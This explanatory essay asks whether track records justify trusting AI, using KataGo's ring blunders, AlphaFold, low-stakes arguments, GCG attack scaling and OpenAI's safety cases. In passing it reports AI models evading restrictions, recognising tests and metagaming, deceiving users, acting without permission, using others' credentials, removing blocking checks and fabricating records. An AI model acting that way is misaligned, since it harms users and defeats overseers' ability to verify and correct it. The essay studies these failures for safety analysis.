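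An experiment checks only the candidates that reach the laboratory, so good designs that the program wrongly discards are lost. A binding test doesn't confirm the predicted shape, because that requires a method such as X-ray crystallography. The test can also be wrong. If one candidate in 1,000 binds and the test gives a false signal for 1% of the rest, testing 1,000 candidates produces one real binder and about ten false ones, which a second experiment has to separate. Biologists can't run such experiments for each of the 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's public database.

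In games, a search can verify some claims. If a chess engine reports a forced checkmate, another program can confirm it by trying every reply and checking that the engine's next move keeps the mate. If the defender has three replies at each of ten turns, the program has about 59,000 lines to check. With 30 replies at each turn, it has about 590 trillion, so quick verification depends on the defender having few choices.

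A search could also have tested KataGo's evaluation of its rings as safe. If each turn offers ten plausible moves near the ring and a capture takes about eight moves, there are 100 million sequences to check, which efficient pruning could cut to as few as 10,000. At ten million visits, KataGo examined far more than 10,000 positions, but its network directed the search elsewhere. Someone would have had to suspect that large groups were at risk to run a separate search that tried to capture every one.

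Most moves in the middle of a Go game can't be checked the way a proof can. The engine estimates that one move is slightly better than another, and only perfect play could fully test that estimate. The program also has to choose a move before its time runs out, whereas a mathematician can discard a proof that fails the check and wait for a better one.

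## When is a good average record enough?

Nobody has proved that a strong Go engine avoids serious blunders, and nobody can check most of its moves. People still use these engines every day, and biologists routinely build on AlphaFold's predictions. Some people cite this in debates about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). They argue that if people can rely on chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold without understanding them, careful engineering and a long track record may be enough for stronger AI systems too.

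In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had taken an unreleased model offline to build new safeguards, after the model got round its restrictions. Dean Ball of OpenAI made the general case for engineering, writing that the answer to such problems was "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* and disagrees in part. He thinks that learning from incidents works if developers use them to find the underlying problem, but that developers who patch one symptom after another are sitting on a "time bomb".

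Their exchange concerned agents built on language models. Applied to narrow systems, the argument has four premises:

1. People rely on chess engines, Go programs and structure predictors without understanding how the networks reach their answers.
2. This has gone well.
3. It has gone well because developers measured performance and repaired faults as they appeared.
4. Stronger and more general systems resemble these programs in the respects that made this possible.

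### What people trust these programs with

We don't fully understand game engines and protein structure predictors. Even KataGo's creator isn't sure why its network misjudges rings of stones. But people mostly rely on these programs for analysis, training and generating hypotheses.

| Use | If the program is wrong | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A student reviews a game with KataGo | The student learns a bad move | Often nothing, until a stronger player objects |
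| A player prepares a chess opening with Stockfish | The player may lose a game | The opponent's reply |
| A crystallographer starts from an AlphaFold prediction | Some refinement work goes to waste | The X-ray data |
| A laboratory makes proteins that a design program proposed | Some candidates don't bind | The binding test |

Most errors in these uses do little harm, and the serious ones are usually caught. Few people have a reason to provoke errors deliberately. A chess player's opponent does, but would need to know which lines the player had prepared.

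How much evidence a user needs depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each success gains *g*, each failure loses *L*, and the program fails with probability *p*. Relying on it is beneficial on average if p × L is less than (1 − p) × g. A program that fails one time in ten is therefore worth using if a failure loses less than nine successes gain. Many uses of AlphaFold easily meet that standard.

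The rule of three turns this into a number of trials. After *n* uses without a failure, *p* could still be as high as about 3/n, so a clean record is enough when

n > 3 × L/g

approximately, for large *L*. If one failure cancels the gain from 10 successes, about 30 clean uses are enough. If it cancels the gain from a million, the user needs about three million, all of them resembling the uses still to come.

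Reliance on these systems has gone well in the sense that people could tolerate the errors, which does not mean the errors were rare or mild. Enthusiasts and professionals studied with KataGo for about three years while it had its ring weakness, and they lost almost nothing by it. A good average was enough for students, but those three years provide no evidence that it would be enough for someone with more at stake.

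Much of the ordinary strength of these programs comes from engineering. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* includes a comment from Wang and colleagues' team on two earlier weaknesses of Go programs, the ladder and a long, complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers wrote targeted countermeasures, and opponents can no longer use either weakness to win consistently against top programs. The only harm from finding these faults was some lost games.

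### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a setting, only the system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes developers to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious damage before anyone has time to retrain the system.

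Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming that every later decision is good. Let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, that grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the limit on total loss after 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which is no better than losing 1 on every decision. After a million decisions the limit is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, and after 100 million it is 0.01 per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system makes its worst mistakes early and learns from them. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the limit allows that loss.

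In a low-stakes setting, developers do not need to anticipate unfamiliar inputs. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, but this does little harm, and developers retrain it on the new inputs. The KataGo project dealt with ring attacks in roughly this way. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence show that retraining may never catch up with a determined attacker, but in a low-stakes setting this is tolerable because the defender loses only some games in each round.

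Mathematicians can prove a bound like the one in Christiano's argument for convex problems, in which no training run can get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly when a good solution is easy to find, but he has no proof.

The argument also requires somebody to find out which decisions were bad. A Go game ends with a score, but a wrong protein structure can go unnoticed until a laboratory solves the real one, and policy advice may take decades to show its effects. Low stakes per decision don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, those steps could still lead to disaster.

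### Conditions that break the argument

KataGo's record in ordinary games did not predict its record against an adversary, because the adversary changed which positions came up. A defender of track records can reply that a system doesn't need to behave well on every conceivable input. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky uses "reliably" to mean in the situations a system will actually be in, which he expects to differ from its training. That standard is reasonable and much weaker than perfect play. But if a system handles money or secrets, those situations include ones that thieves set up to exploit it.

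A Go engine's worst blunder affects only one game, but agents built on language models can take irreversible actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists some of the failures that the company tests for in its GPT-6.2 models, including destructive actions and the exposure of sensitive data. Improving the model later can't undo the leak of a password. The harm also depends on the system the agent works in, since a deleted file matters much less if there is a backup.

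An average failure rate doesn't show whether many copies of a program will fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a program that fails one day in every 1,000. If the programs fail independently, about one clinic has trouble on a typical day, and the others can take its patients. If all the clinics run the same network and the same kind of input makes it fail everywhere, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 1,000. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the identical programs have about a 48% chance of running for two years without a failure.

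Buying from different suppliers may not help much, since Go programs from different teams share the ring weakness.

Some systems change their own inputs. A game engine's moves influence which positions it meets, but each new game resets the board. By contrast, a trading program's orders move the prices it reads next, and a coding agent may later have to work on its own code. The longer these systems run, the less their situation resembles the tests, and no one can predict how far the two will diverge.

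Language models can often tell a test from real use, which is a further complication. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* (2026) reports that one model identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time when asked.

Metagaming, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a test is measuring, doesn't always make the model behave better in tests. OpenAI studied models that often metagame and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, though they didn't directly measure behaviour in real use. A chess engine doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates a position the same way whether or not it is being tested.

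### What Go shows about AI in general

KataGo is far stronger than any professional, yet it lost to an opponent that novices can beat. The researchers who attacked it infer that greater capability doesn't by itself make a system robust.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes that Go programs had learned only approximations of liberties and the life or death of groups, which were close enough to work in training. These concepts are among the first a human player learns, and Go has few concepts overall. The essay's author had been certain that the programs had learned them soundly. The essay leaves open whether KataGo had one or two faults that further training could remove, or many. Tseng and colleagues' later attacks, which used new kinds of ring and the unrelated gift trick, make it more likely that there are many in Go.

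Critics have several replies. A commenter on the essay pointed to the heavy computing behind the exploit and thought it misleading to say that humans beat the program. The commenter argued that if someone could query a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times and work out a way to beat him, it would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

The essay's author replied that players have always prepared with computers and books, and that a prepared win still counts. For somebody who relies on the program, whether attackers can carry out the search and how often they can reuse the result matter more than who deserves the credit. The search for the ring attack took a lot of computing, but it only had to succeed once, because Pelrine could then win by hand.

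Humans have blind spots too, as critics point out, and the comparison with Carlsen suggests why these may look milder than they are. Nobody can freeze a champion and play a million games against him, so nobody knows how badly a frozen champion would lose. But real champions learn from their losses. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would watch for rings in the next game, while every deployed copy of a network keeps making the same error until its developers retrain it.

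Go networks may also be poor stand-ins for modern AI because they are small and narrowly trained. KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, while a language model with 14 billion parameters, modest by current standards, needs about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. KataGo also learns only from games against itself, a method that multi-agent learning specialists have long known doesn't guarantee unexploitable play.

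Wu's comments on the essay partly support this reply. He estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. They are so rare among professionals that a notable case usually makes the Go news. He was more than 70% confident that this scarcity, combined with the network's convolutions, was the main cause.

A transformer and a network trained on human games both had the ring weakness. Broader training data would still contain rare cases, which attackers look for. A larger network with broader training might still have no such gap, and researchers can test on language models whether size and breadth make up for the rare cases.

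### Do larger language models become harder to attack?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Several of them, including Tseng and Gleave, had also worked on the Go attacks. They first trained models from two families, Pythia (about 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email.

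The researchers' main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It then repeatedly uses the model's gradients to find replacements for these tokens that push the model towards the wrong answer. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they measured vulnerability rather than lack of skill.

Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they detected spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when they judged which of two words was longer.

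Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen models that had received safety training to make them refuse harmful requests. Among these models, every increase in size made the attack less successful. The researchers think the safety training explains this, because in their experiments with adversarial training, in which a model trains on successful attacks, larger models learned more from each example.

They then compared how much computing each side needs. On the spam task, when a defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computing to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. To keep that rate from rising, the defender would therefore have to increase its computing faster than the attacker. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they studied, but it shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that sufficiently large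 models might eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. Their largest models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result doesn't settle which side has the advantage now.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) directly measured how much computation the GCG attack needs against Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. A 15-fold increase in model size raised the computation needed about 20-fold. With a fixed amount of computation, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

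Part of that increase probably comes from model size alone, because GCG runs the target model at every step and the compute per step grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. The same number of steps would take about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times larger, so only about a third more steps would account for the rest. The higher cost still deters attackers with little money, but this is a different kind of protection from a model no longer making the mistake.

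*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes current language models as still vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. It adds that red-teaming, or attacking a model before release to find its faults, regularly misses some faults.

The language-model results thus support a modest version of the attackers' inference. Safety training works better on larger models, but size alone doesn't reliably protect them. The Go results are consistent with this, since KataGo became harder to attack only after its developers trained it on attacks.

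### What developers measure in general systems

People also usually describe the reliability of general AI systems with average records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It reports 50% and 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but in this example the horizon depends heavily on the reliability a user requires.

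METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. Extended to a 99% success rate, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because seven seconds is far shorter than most of METR's tasks, but the usable task length clearly shrinks fast as the required reliability rises.

An 80% horizon is still an average over METR's tasks of a given length. It could describe a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, or one that always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. It also doesn't distinguish a model that fails by stopping and reporting that it is stuck from one that fails by deleting the user's files.

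Records from real use can be more informative than standard tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers took about 1.3 million anonymised conversations with earlier models, had a new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. When the rate of a problem changed significantly between versions, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For one model, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from its release.

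This engineering approach works well for failures that are common enough to count. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in 1.3 million conversations could still occur as often as about once in 430,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations would see more than 2,000 cases.

Ordinary testing has also stopped a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests found that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These faults were frequent enough to appear in tests, which supports Ball's position. The case doesn't show how well the same tests would catch a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

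### From a record to a safety case

Some industries where learning from accidents would be unacceptable require developers to argue that a system is safe before it operates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a record of past performance, a safety case has to give reasons why that performance should continue, and critics can challenge those reasons before anything goes wrong.

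AI developers took up the idea of safety cases a few years ago. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what these arguments might look like, and warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

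On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

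The guidelines ask for evidence about how training shapes the model. Under them, developers should review the training data, by machine and by hand, and repair tasks that reward cheating. They should also adjust the programs that grade the model to penalise exploiting flaws in a task. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. Mowshowitz's outline of the post also lists worst-case stress tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

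Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, that a second person must also look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk independently, and present both in a dissent report. The training team has to answer that report. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding may invalidate the safety case, the company should stop every run that depends on it.

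The stress tests and the dissent report both look for failures, so a clean result is only as informative as the search was thorough. The vetoes help if commercial pressure would otherwise override evidence of a problem, but they do nothing about a fault that nobody has found. Mowshowitz welcomes the list but worries about its method of enumerating risks, and he doesn't think completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

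OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases. In December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed that all companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this.

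OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence for these safety cases is limited. It can't test a model in every possible situation, so it relies on substitutes, and some serious failures may be too rare to appear in everyday use. It therefore runs auditor agents, AI programs with large computing budgets that change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. This is similar to how a Go adversary is trained. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core part of its safety cases.

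It also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This weakens the premise that stronger systems resemble the ones people already trust, even for two models from the same company.

Outside assessors now examine some of these claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, though on terms that he thinks fall short of the access its chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will assess four claims:

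- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use rests on a track record and has the same weaknesses as any track record. The claim about red-teaming depends on how good the attackers are. Unlike the other two, the claim about training concerns why a model would behave well, so it could support predictions about situations nobody has tried, but it is also harder to establish. KataGo's training rewarded only good results at Go, yet the resulting network could not reliably judge ring-shaped groups of stones.
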